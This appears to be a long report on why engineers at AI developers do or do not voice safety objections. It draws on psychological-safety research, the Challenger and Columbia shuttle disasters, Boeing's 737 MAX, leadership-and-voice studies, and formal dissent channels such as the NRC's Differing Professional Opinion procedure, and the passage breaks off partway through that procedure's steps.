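Teams with more psychological safety probably voice more objections. The correlations support this even after allowing for inflated figures, and the interviews and hospital observations help explain why. But for most of this evidence, a good manager or a history of objections that went well could explain both the psychological safety and the openness.

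Psychological safety varies from team to team, so an objection that engineers can raise within their own team may still not reach the people who decide. The team might agree within an hour that the classifier has a hole, and then find that nobody wants to tell the head of the launch. Edmondson saw something similar in a product development team at the furniture company, where some members wanted to carry out their assignment without questioning it because they worried about "getting their hands slapped" by management.

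Even if an objection reaches the head of the launch, the engineer's sense of safety gives that person no new reason to act on it. A team can be psychologically safe even when the company has already decided what to do.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the later steps matter. Suppose a team notices 20 serious flaws in a year and raises 10 of them. Five of those reach someone who can act, and that person gets two fixed.

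| Situation | Flaws raised | Reach someone who can act | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Safer team raises 80% | 16 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Safer team, but only a quarter get through | 16 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Original team, but everything gets through | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Making the team psychologically safer helps if the other steps stay the same. But if the extra messages overwhelm the people who have to read them, the company may fix fewer flaws than before. In this example, it would do better to leave the team as it is and make sure someone reads every message.

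The claim that psychological safety makes launches safer has the weakest evidence. Edmondson could not show that open hospital units made fewer errors, and the correlation between psychological safety and objective performance is only 0.07. Psychological safety also makes it easier to suggest things a company has good reason to discourage, such as skipping a test. Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Pearsall and Ellis (2011), in which strongly utilitarian teams were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high.

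Too much psychological safety may also hurt performance. *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports on five studies in different workplaces. Moderate levels of psychological safety were associated with better performance of regular duties, but performance declined at high levels. The decline was smaller where people felt collectively accountable for results. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli uses the example of a nurse giving medicine, who should follow the standard protocol every time and not experiment.

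That example is less simple than it sounds, because the nurse who should follow the protocol also needs to speak up when the wrong drug is hanging by the bed. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* objects to treating nursing as routine work. It also calls the declines very small and argues that they rest on sparse data and conflict with some of the researchers' own statistical models. The site exists to promote psychological safety, so it is not neutral, but its objections are specific and make the decline look uncertain.

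A study of 545 public schools in New York City gives some support to the point about accountability. According to Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, the schools that did best over time on a federal performance target combined relatively low psychological safety with strong accountability. The researchers were surprised, and suggested that without accountability people may speak freely about things that don't help the work. But psychological safety wasn't low in absolute terms even at these schools, so the study doesn't show what happens when people are really afraid.

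Preparing a model for launch involves both kinds of work. Running the promised tests the same way each time is routine, and a relaxed team might get sloppy about it. Looking for a failure that no test covers is closer to the learning behavior Edmondson studied. Neither Eldor and colleagues nor the school researchers measured whether people objected less when they felt very safe, so their results give a developer little reason to worry about that effect. The results suggest giving someone clear responsibility for following up when an engineer reports a gap in a classifier.

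## Deadlines and pressure to ship

Production pressure is pressure to meet dates or output targets that competes with safety for time and attention. It can weaken or defeat an engineer's objection even when the engineer feels safe among colleagues and nobody threatens them. The best-documented example comes from spaceflight, where engineers objected to a launch the evening before and their own managers reversed the objection within hours.

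### How a date acts on an objection

Testers find fewer flaws when they have less time. Suppose a classifier fails in one coding session out of 100. A tester who runs 300 sessions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but a tester with time for only 50 has about a 40% chance. Cutting testing from six weeks to one could therefore cause a team to miss a flaw it would almost certainly have found, without anyone feeling that they had skipped anything.

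Tired people also make more mistakes. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that many contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center had worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue and shift work there contributed to a serious liquid oxygen incident less than five minutes before a planned liftoff on January 6, 1986.

Delay also gets more expensive as the date approaches. Let *q* be the chance that a flaw is serious, *L* the loss if it is, and *D* the cost of delay. Waiting makes sense if

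*qL* > *D*

or, equivalently, if *q* is greater than *D*/*L*. Set *L* at 100. Three months before launch *D* might be 5, so a 5% chance of a serious flaw justifies waiting. A week before launch, when customers have made plans, *D* might be 40, and the same flaw now needs a 40% chance. This is partly reasonable, because the delay really does cost more. But the company chose to announce the date, and whoever announced it may count personal embarrassment as part of *D*.

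Under pressure, a company may also shift the burden of proof from the team to the objector. Normally the team must show that a model is ready, say by showing that the chance of a serious flaw is below 5%. If the objector must instead show that the model is *not* ready, the company might launch unless that chance is above 95%. An engineer with a few dozen test sessions might estimate it at 30%, which would delay the launch under the normal rule but not under the reversed one. Short testing makes this worse because it leaves more estimates between the two thresholds.

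Finally, small exceptions add up. If six launches in a row each accept a classifier that misses 20% more attacks than the one before, the sixth misses about three times as many as the original, even though nobody approved an increase that large. Each launch that goes well also makes the previous exception look harmless. An engineer who objects to the sixth has to explain why 20% is too much now when it was accepted five times before.

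### The night before Challenger

NASA had promised that its space shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, and planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained the program, and the commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. Customers expected their launches on time, and the commission thought such commitments may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns.

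Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a secondary O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

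On January 27, 1986, NASA postponed Challenger's launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called a meeting of engineers, who were alarmed. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall managers in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting the shuttle program's management. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

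A longer call began at 8:45 p.m., linking Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal expert, explained that cold O-rings would be harder and would seal more slowly. He compared it to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. After the 53°F flight, engineers had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more had got past on the colder flight. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying to get data on the cold rubber since October.

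Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who headed its booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Mulloy did not accept their reasoning. By his own account, he argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. He doubted that the remark about April was transmitted over the phone line. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's wishes. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately.

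The break lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the damage. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching and that nobody asked for his view of the final decision.

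At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. After the call, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida. He could see why they questioned the 53°F limit, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. They told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings.

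Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, his team tried and failed to prove that it wasn't ready. He realized only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's seals held, so a "proof" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

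Pressure came from the customer as well as the date. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him, but Lund testified that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

### Rule-breaking or routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine, she changed her mind in the National Archives, where she concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used.

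*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes how the space shuttle program came to accept booster damage, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. When engineers found unexpected damage to a booster, they first treated it as an increased risk. They then analyzed it, fixed a local cause and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Most flights came back with no booster anomalies, so the fixes seemed to work. When new damage appeared, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted. Everyone expected some damage anyway, because the shuttle was a new design and meant for reuse. Engineers took part in this as much as managers did, and both felt they were following procedure.

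In this account, production pressure shaped what people considered reasonable before they weighed their options. Concern about cost and schedule kept the booster group from stopping flights for the long tests it needed. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline because expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument.

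After the accident, two investigators compared temperature and booster damage across all the launches and found a clear link. Thiokol's engineers already had the data, but nobody had made the comparison. More time might have helped, although Vaughan also blames habit, since people relied on their usual methods in an unusual situation.

People on the call could not tell how many others had doubts. Some had useful information but kept quiet because they felt too junior or too far from the recent work. While the line was muted, people in Alabama and Florida could not hear the Utah engineers still objecting. Those engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected NASA to stop the launch.

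Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's rules about what to report upward, and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. Mulloy's testimony fits this, because he thought the seals were an issue to handle at his own level and saw no violation of any launch criterion. Aldrich, however, testified that the program required managers to bring critical problems to him, and that reviews of the seals in 1985 had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels. Vaughan makes a strong case that nobody meant harm, but Aldrich's testimony makes it harder to accept her claim that nobody broke a rule.

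Much of the dispute is over who decides what counts as critical. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have alerted Aldrich. The threat of punishment will do little to change the decisions of managers who sincerely believe they are following the rules. Having someone outside the team review the whole series of exceptions would probably help more. The commission found that NASA had no system requiring all levels of management to consider waivers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings.

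### A warning that could wait until 2020

A schedule can also determine when a company repairs a known defect. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) examines Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in its first two years of service. Its chapter on production pressure discusses a 2016 survey about undue pressure, and another covers a single defect in detail.

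In August 2017, Boeing discovered a defect in the alert that tells pilots when two sensors disagree about the angle at which the wing meets the air. The alert worked only with an optional extra display, which fewer than 20% of the planes had. Boeing decided after an internal review that the fault did not affect safety, so it put off the repair until a software update in 2020, when it expected a new version of the plane to enter service.

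That October, one employee wrote to a colleague that Boeing should send pilots a bulletin about what they might be missing. The colleague preferred a different kind of notice, on the grounds that the fault was not a safety issue and pilots had no special procedure to follow. Boeing sent neither. By the time a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the company had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert.

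Both crashes involved faulty data from these sensors. Boeing and the US aviation regulator maintain that the alert was not critical to safety, while Indonesian investigators found that its absence had made the crew less aware of their situation. The committee's account of the defect does not show that a deadline caused the decision. It does show that once Boeing had decided the fault was not a safety issue, the company could postpone the repair to a convenient date, and the employee had few grounds left for objecting.

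### When urgency makes people report

A close deadline can also make people more willing to speak. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) tested this with an experiment on the "mum effect", people's reluctance to pass on bad news. Park's dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), gives the details in a chapter with the same title as the paper.

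Park recruited 192 students and kept the 159 who finished and passed a check that they had understood the scenario. Each played a member of a software team that had found a serious problem in one of a product's two main modules. Half imagined that delivery was a month away and that the company would miss the date unless someone fixed the problem soon. For the others, delivery was 12 months away. Park also varied whether the faulty module came from an outside supplier or was the student's own work. The students then rated how likely they were to tell their boss.

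Students who felt more urgency were more convinced that someone ought to report the problem, and felt more personally responsible for reporting it. Both beliefs went with greater willingness to report. Urgency had no significant direct effect on willingness. Multiplying the strengths of the links along each path and adding the results gives a small total indirect effect: a student who felt one standard deviation more urgency would be about 0.12 standard deviations more willing to report.

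Students with a month left rated the urgency at about 6.4 on a seven-point scale, and those with a year left still rated it at about 5.1, so Park compared a very urgent deadline with an urgent one. Park also asked students what they would do in a story where they had no job to lose.

These results are compatible with what happened at Thiokol. In Park's scenario, reporting the problem was the best way to meet the date, because a month might be enough to fix it, whereas Boisjoly was asking NASA to miss a date. Park and colleagues suggest that managers stress how little time there is to correct defects before delivery, which seems sensible while there is still enough time to correct them. But an engineer who needs three weeks to repair a classifier eight days before a launch would have to ask for a delay, as Boisjoly did.

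The students were also more willing to report when the supplier was at fault. If this holds at AI developers, someone who did not build the classifier may find it easier to report the hole than the person who built it.

### Launch dates at AI companies

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly. Sam, who had worked at a large company, said no one was hostile to her suggestions, but teams might tell her they had no time because they had to launch. Leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations.

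Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any major change would mean a delay. Reviews at the design stage went better, because a team could still change direction easily. Frequent reorganizations made early contact harder to maintain, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

Metrics had much the same effect as dates. Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and few had a comparable figure for harm. Like Lund, the intern had to prove that going ahead was a mistake. His company depended on keeping users engaged, and he had to look for evidence that it would lose less money by slowing its product down than by leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong.

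Some interviewees also saw a risk to themselves. Sam said that loudly demanding more brakes was "a risky thing to do" because the process did not provide for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to tell a team one day to pull a product just before launch, with no protection if he did. A director outside the ethics teams told Ali and colleagues that launches were reviewed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticized his company, including his own part of it, for racially biased algorithms.

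Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the study can't show how common these experiences were. Most of the concerns were about fairness, not dangerous capabilities. Many of the interviewees also had no official point at which to object. Frontier developers have since given their staff one by making some safety reviews compulsory.

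Required tests can still be rushed. Press reports described shortened testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 and of later models in 2025. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) gives the most direct account of a release date overriding a safety concern. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. In Business Standard's longer version of the article, the employees said the company added no security measures. The break-in at Hugging Face followed months later.

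According to a summary of The New York Times article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people report. The company has also paused training since the incident, so its schedule can change.

The newspaper saw messages containing the warning, so the evidence for it is not only people's memories. The emails also reached people who could have acted on them. The executives' reported reply was about the release date and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough, though they may have considered that question. Better monitoring might not have prevented the later attack. Judging that would require knowing which tests the employees wanted OpenAI to monitor and how quickly someone could have stopped those tests.

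## How leaders invite or discourage bad news

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring, and the executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly. Colleagues who hear about an exchange like that learn something about their leaders that they could not learn from a safety framework. "Leadership style," the usual term for this, covers asking for objections, reacting to them and acting on them, and a leader can be good at one of these and bad at another.

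The difference affects whether an engineer speaks up. Suppose a launch lead warmly thanks everyone who objects but almost never changes anything. An engineer might put the risk of personal harm at only 0.02, but also put the chance of changing a decision at 0.02. If the engineer cares twice as much about avoiding the harm as about getting a better decision, as before, *pB* is 0.2 and *rC* is 0.4, so the engineer stays silent.

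### Asking for objections

People low in a hierarchy probably need an invitation to speak up more than their superiors do. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied this in intensive care units for newborns, where doctors have much higher status than nurses and respiratory therapists. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 units in the United States and Canada. Nurses and therapists rated whether the doctors in charge encouraged nurses to take initiative, asked other professions for input and valued everyone's opinions equally. Nembhard and Edmondson call this leader inclusiveness, meaning words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They left out the doctors' self-ratings because doctors might think they were inclusive when nobody else did.

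Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than therapists. The gap between doctors and other staff was smaller in units with more inclusive doctors. Doctors' inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. Staff in the more inclusive units were also more eager to work on improving care.

That 55% is probably too high, because the same nurses and therapists rated both the doctors and their own sense of safety. The questionnaire also combines asking for input with reacting to it, so a doctor who asked for input and then sneered at it would presumably lose points for not valuing opinions. Nembhard and Edmondson plausibly argue that an invitation soon stops working if the leader doesn't appreciate the answer, but they did not test this separately or count objections. *Linking leader inclusiveness to work unit performance*, a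 later study that followed staff at a large hospital over time, also found an association between inclusive leaders and psychological safety, which was strongest in units that were performing badly.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, came closer to measuring whether people speak up. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. They compared managerial openness, which means listening to subordinates' ideas and taking an interest in them, with transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision of the organization's future. Both were associated with more speaking up in the large survey. Among the shift managers, only openness was associated with it after Detert and Burris accounted for how much each manager had spoken up before.

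Openness explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the survey and 2% among the shift managers. Detert and Burris suspect that these figures are low, because restaurant workers who dislike a boss can easily find another job, and openness may matter more to people who are stuck with their employer. It isn't clear which group AI researchers belong to. Rival companies would readily hire many of them, but leaving may mean giving up valuable shares.

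The openness that Detert and Burris measured is different from an open-door policy, because a manager can announce that the door is always open and still look at the clock when someone comes in to talk.

### Two trials in simulated operating rooms

All of this evidence is correlational, so it may partly reflect outspoken staff making managers more open. Two randomized trials avoid this problem. Researchers changed the leader's manner in one and trained the people who might speak up in the other.

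In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The students had just practiced the basic steps on a simulator, burning the tissue and then cutting it. The senior surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen half of them with lines such as "Your opinion is important," and told the others things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon then deliberately told each student to cut without burning first.

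Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the order and did not cut. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues report that 23 of the 28 encouraged students did so (82%), compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged ones (30%). With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect for a few sentences from a surgeon. No group worked with a surgeon who behaved neutrally, so we can't tell from this comparison whether encouragement made students more likely to speak up or discouragement made them less likely to.

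*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. The workshop covered reasons for speaking up and ways of doing it, with some role-play. About half the participants took it before a simulated case, and the rest took it afterwards. In the simulation, according to the trial's registry entry, *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse inappropriately switched on a speakerphone, and a colleague gave a wrong treatment order in an emergency. Raemer and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to any of the three events.

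Together, the trials suggest that a company would do better to work on its leaders' manner than to send its engineers on a course. The comparison probably doesn't deserve much weight, though, because the trials differed in almost every other way too.

The students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they could be fairly sure they were right. The anesthesiologists were experienced doctors facing less clear situations, and uncertainty about the issue was among the hurdles to speaking up that they mentioned most often. They also mentioned respect for experience and the repercussions they expected, and training the person who speaks up does little to change either.

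The anesthesiologists' trial could easily have missed a useful effect. If the workshop raised the share of people who speak up from 50% to 70%, a trial with about 35 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference more often than not. Neither trial followed anyone into a real operation, and people who have worked under a harsh surgeon for years may not believe a sudden change in what the surgeon says.

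### Reacting to them

A manager who asks for criticism may still hold it against the person who supplies it. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. According to a summary by the Institute for PR, a public relations research organization, Burris first collected data from 281 restaurants and found that employees who more often challenged accepted practices got worse performance ratings, while those who supported them got better ones.

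To rule out the possibility that challengers really were worse at their jobs, Burris had 45 business students and working professionals play managers and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In another experiment, with 51 teams of four undergraduates, challengers again received lower ratings and less support for their ideas. The experiments were small and the participants had no real subordinates, but the results agree with the restaurant findings.

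Other researchers have found that people who speak up get better ratings, as Burris and colleagues (2022) acknowledge. The findings may differ partly because of what people say when they speak up. Suggesting a better testing tool makes a manager look good, while "this classifier isn't ready" may sound like criticism of the manager's last three months of work.

Managers who doubt themselves seem to take criticism especially badly. In a field study, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014, *Managing to Stay in the Dark*) found that managers who felt less able to do their job asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less competent as managers asked for less input, gave harsher judgments of an employee who spoke up and were less inclined to use the employee's ideas. Fast and colleagues attributed this to defensiveness about a threatened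 ego. If they are right, a company that promotes a brilliant researcher to launch lead without any help in managing people may get a leader who avoids bad news.

A close relationship with the boss may not help as much as one would expect. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research on warnings and objections by Hurst and colleagues. Contrary to their expectations, employees with strong relationships to their leaders did not raise more challenging messages, and leaders were not more receptive to them.

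### Acting on them

Researchers know least about what leaders do after the conversation ends. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of studies on what happens after employees speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) found that one of the most common measures, managers' "endorsement" of what an employee said, is used for many different responses. A manager who likes an idea may not have spent any time on it, let alone changed a launch date. Burris and colleagues also point out that theories about how managers rate outspoken employees don't explain whether anyone carries out those employees' ideas.

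It also matters whether the listener has any power. Detert, Burris and colleagues argue in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013) that speaking up can help or hurt a unit, depending on who hears it. An engineer who tells only equally junior colleagues about a flaw in a classifier worries them without getting it fixed.

In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) studied how employees view leaders at different levels. They conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large high-tech company, choosing units that had scored high or low on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

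But their reasons depended on how senior the leader was. With the immediate boss, people mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because they thought the boss couldn't do anything. With leaders higher up, fear was more common, and those who expected nothing to happen thought the leader wasn't interested. An engineer may therefore have a sympathetic boss who lacks the authority to delay a launch, and be afraid to approach the executive who has it.

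Detert and Treviño attribute much of employees' fear of senior leaders to an almost automatic deference to authority rather than to anything the leaders had done. A vice president who behaves just like a friendly team lead may still scare people. The evidence comes from interviews about beliefs at one company, so it can't show how often anyone actually held back, but a famous case from NASA closely matches the findings.

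### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager, to try to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report counted this as the first of three requests for images.

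That same Friday, before anyone had analyzed the strike, program managers indicated that they saw no safety problem and no need to work on it over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked anyway. Their computer model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces of debris and did not account for the tiles' denser, stronger lower layer. The Board pointed out that the foam was about 400 times larger than those test pieces, so nobody knew how accurate the model was in this case. The engineers never fully explained the assumptions behind their analysis to the managers.

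On Sunday, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, emailed an engineering manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

Linda Ham chaired the mission management team, which was supposed to meet every day but met five times during the 16-day flight. On January 21, the team discussed other problems, including a leaking water separator and a jammed camera, before the foam strike. Ham said the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much anyone could do about it. She wanted to know whether NASA had had good reasons to keep flying after an earlier foam loss. If the reasons were bad, NASA might have to delay the next mission, which she was helping to manage. After reading them, she emailed her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She had not questioned that rationale when managers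 accepted it at a review she attended.

Ham asked questions and could be harshly critical, but her questions were about the next flight. Anyone worried about the current flight would have had to change the subject to say so.

Engineers at a contractor were worried too, and their manager called NASA the same day to ask how to get pictures. On January 22, Ham looked for someone with an official requirement for the pictures, found nobody and ended the effort to get them. The engineers assessing the damage badly wanted the pictures, but NASA had not made their group a formal "Tiger Team", so no program manager was responsible for it. They were also in the same position as the Thiokol engineers before Challenger, because they needed evidence of damage to justify asking for the pictures that might show it.

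Rocha had another chance to speak up eight days before Columbia was due to return, but did not take it. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* recounts an interview several months later in which he said he "just couldn't do it" because he was "too low down", and held his hand above his head to show where Ham was. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

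Rocha kept quiet without being threatened. An unanswered email and the chair's earlier statement that the matter was not a factor were enough, on top of the deference that Detert and Treviño describe. Spaceflight Now's account of the report quotes the Board's criticism of "ineffective leadership", but the Board also called the attitudes of both managers and engineers overconfident. It counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, so the chair's manner was not the only problem, though a more approachable chair might have changed the outcome.

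Ham's remark that little could be done also shows how a leader can make bad news seem not worth seeking by implying that no remedy exists. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. A launch lead who tells the engineer that "we can't retrain the classifier in eight days anyway" makes the same mistake if extra monitoring or a narrower release would be enough.

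### Founders, missions and AI developers

None of these researchers studied leaders at an AI developer, and companies more readily publish their invitations to disagree than how their leaders respond to disagreement. For example, Anthropic has a rule that internal criticism of draft Risk Reports goes to the board, which makes it harder for a leader to suppress. Outsiders cannot tell from this rule how leaders treat the critic afterward or how often they change a plan.

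The warning about monitoring at OpenAI is one of the few exchanges for which reports give the seniority of both sides. The employees reached top executives and received a reply, which is more than Rocha got. The claim that the company then added no security measures comes from the employees themselves. If they are right, the company heard the warning but failed to act on it, and making executives more approachable would not have fixed that.

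Founders may inspire more deference than other executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. Employees had reasons to sign other than loyalty to Altman, including the value of their shares. Still, an engineer who doubted his judgment on a launch could reasonably have concluded that few colleagues would agree. The episode also shows that staff at an AI developer will defy the people formally in charge when they feel strongly and have their colleagues' support.

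Detert and Treviño found that the leaders who matter most to whether employees speak up are those who can settle a unit's main uncertainties. In research and development, these were the division heads. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people at or near the top make the final decision on a risky model. If the finding carries over, engineers' willingness to object may depend more on what they believe about a handful of executives than on anything their team lead does.

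Belief in a company's mission could make engineers more or less likely to object. Someone who joined to make AI safe has a strong personal reason to oppose an unsafe launch, even with little hope of success. But leaders at these companies argue that the world is safer if careful developers remain among the leaders in AI, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. An engineer who accepts this will think a delay harms safety as well as revenue. Suppose a serious flaw would cause a loss of 100, and the engineer's estimate of the loss from delay rises from 40 to 60. To justify waiting, the engineer would now have to believe there is a 60% chance that the flaw is real, up from 40%.

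The restaurant study contains a small hint that inspiring leaders can have this effect. Detert and Burris remark that people can find some transformational behavior "both empowering and confining", and in one of their graphs, lower-rated shift managers spoke up less when their boss was more inspiring. They did not discuss that pattern, and it comes from a few hundred people in casual dining, so it is little more than a reason to repeat the study at an AI developer.

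## Formal dissent channels in nuclear power, spaceflight and hospitals

An engineer's boss may not have the power to delay a launch, and the engineer may be afraid of the executive who does. Many organizations that handle dangerous technology therefore have a formal dissent channel, a written procedure for raising an objection outside the ordinary chain of command. Some of these channels are decades old, and the organizations that run them have published a fair amount about how staff use them. The results are hard to compare, partly because the channels have very different powers.

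### What a channel can do

| Kind of channel | What the objector gets | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Someone receives the report | Whether anyone weighs it |
| Guardian or ombudsman | Advice, support and a go-between | Whether the person in charge acts |
| Written-answer procedure | A decision with reasons | Whether it comes in time |
| Power to halt work | A stop until someone decides | Whether anyone dares to use it |

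For an engineer deciding whether to speak up, a guardian mainly lowers *r*, the chance that speaking up harms the engineer. A procedure that requires a written answer is meant to raise *p*, the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and a power to halt work could raise *p* much more. A hotline raises *p* little unless someone competent follows up the reports.

In *Stifling Dissent* (2020), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reviewed dissent channels at six US government bodies and made a similar but simpler distinction. Some channels only make leaders aware of dissent, while others investigate the disputed issue and reach a conclusion. The group found the investigating kind mostly at agencies where the disagreements are technical.

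### Filing a differing professional opinion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has one of the oldest written-answer procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates it to about 1976, apparently after some of its staff had raised technical concerns in public. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps as they stood until this year:

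1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or the responsible managers.
2. If that fails, the employee files a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest panel members.
3. A program manager has 10 business days to check that the objection qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it in a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker.
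4. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days, normally with three members, including one from the employee's list. A senior manager or adviser leads it, usually from another office, and no member may have authority over the employee.
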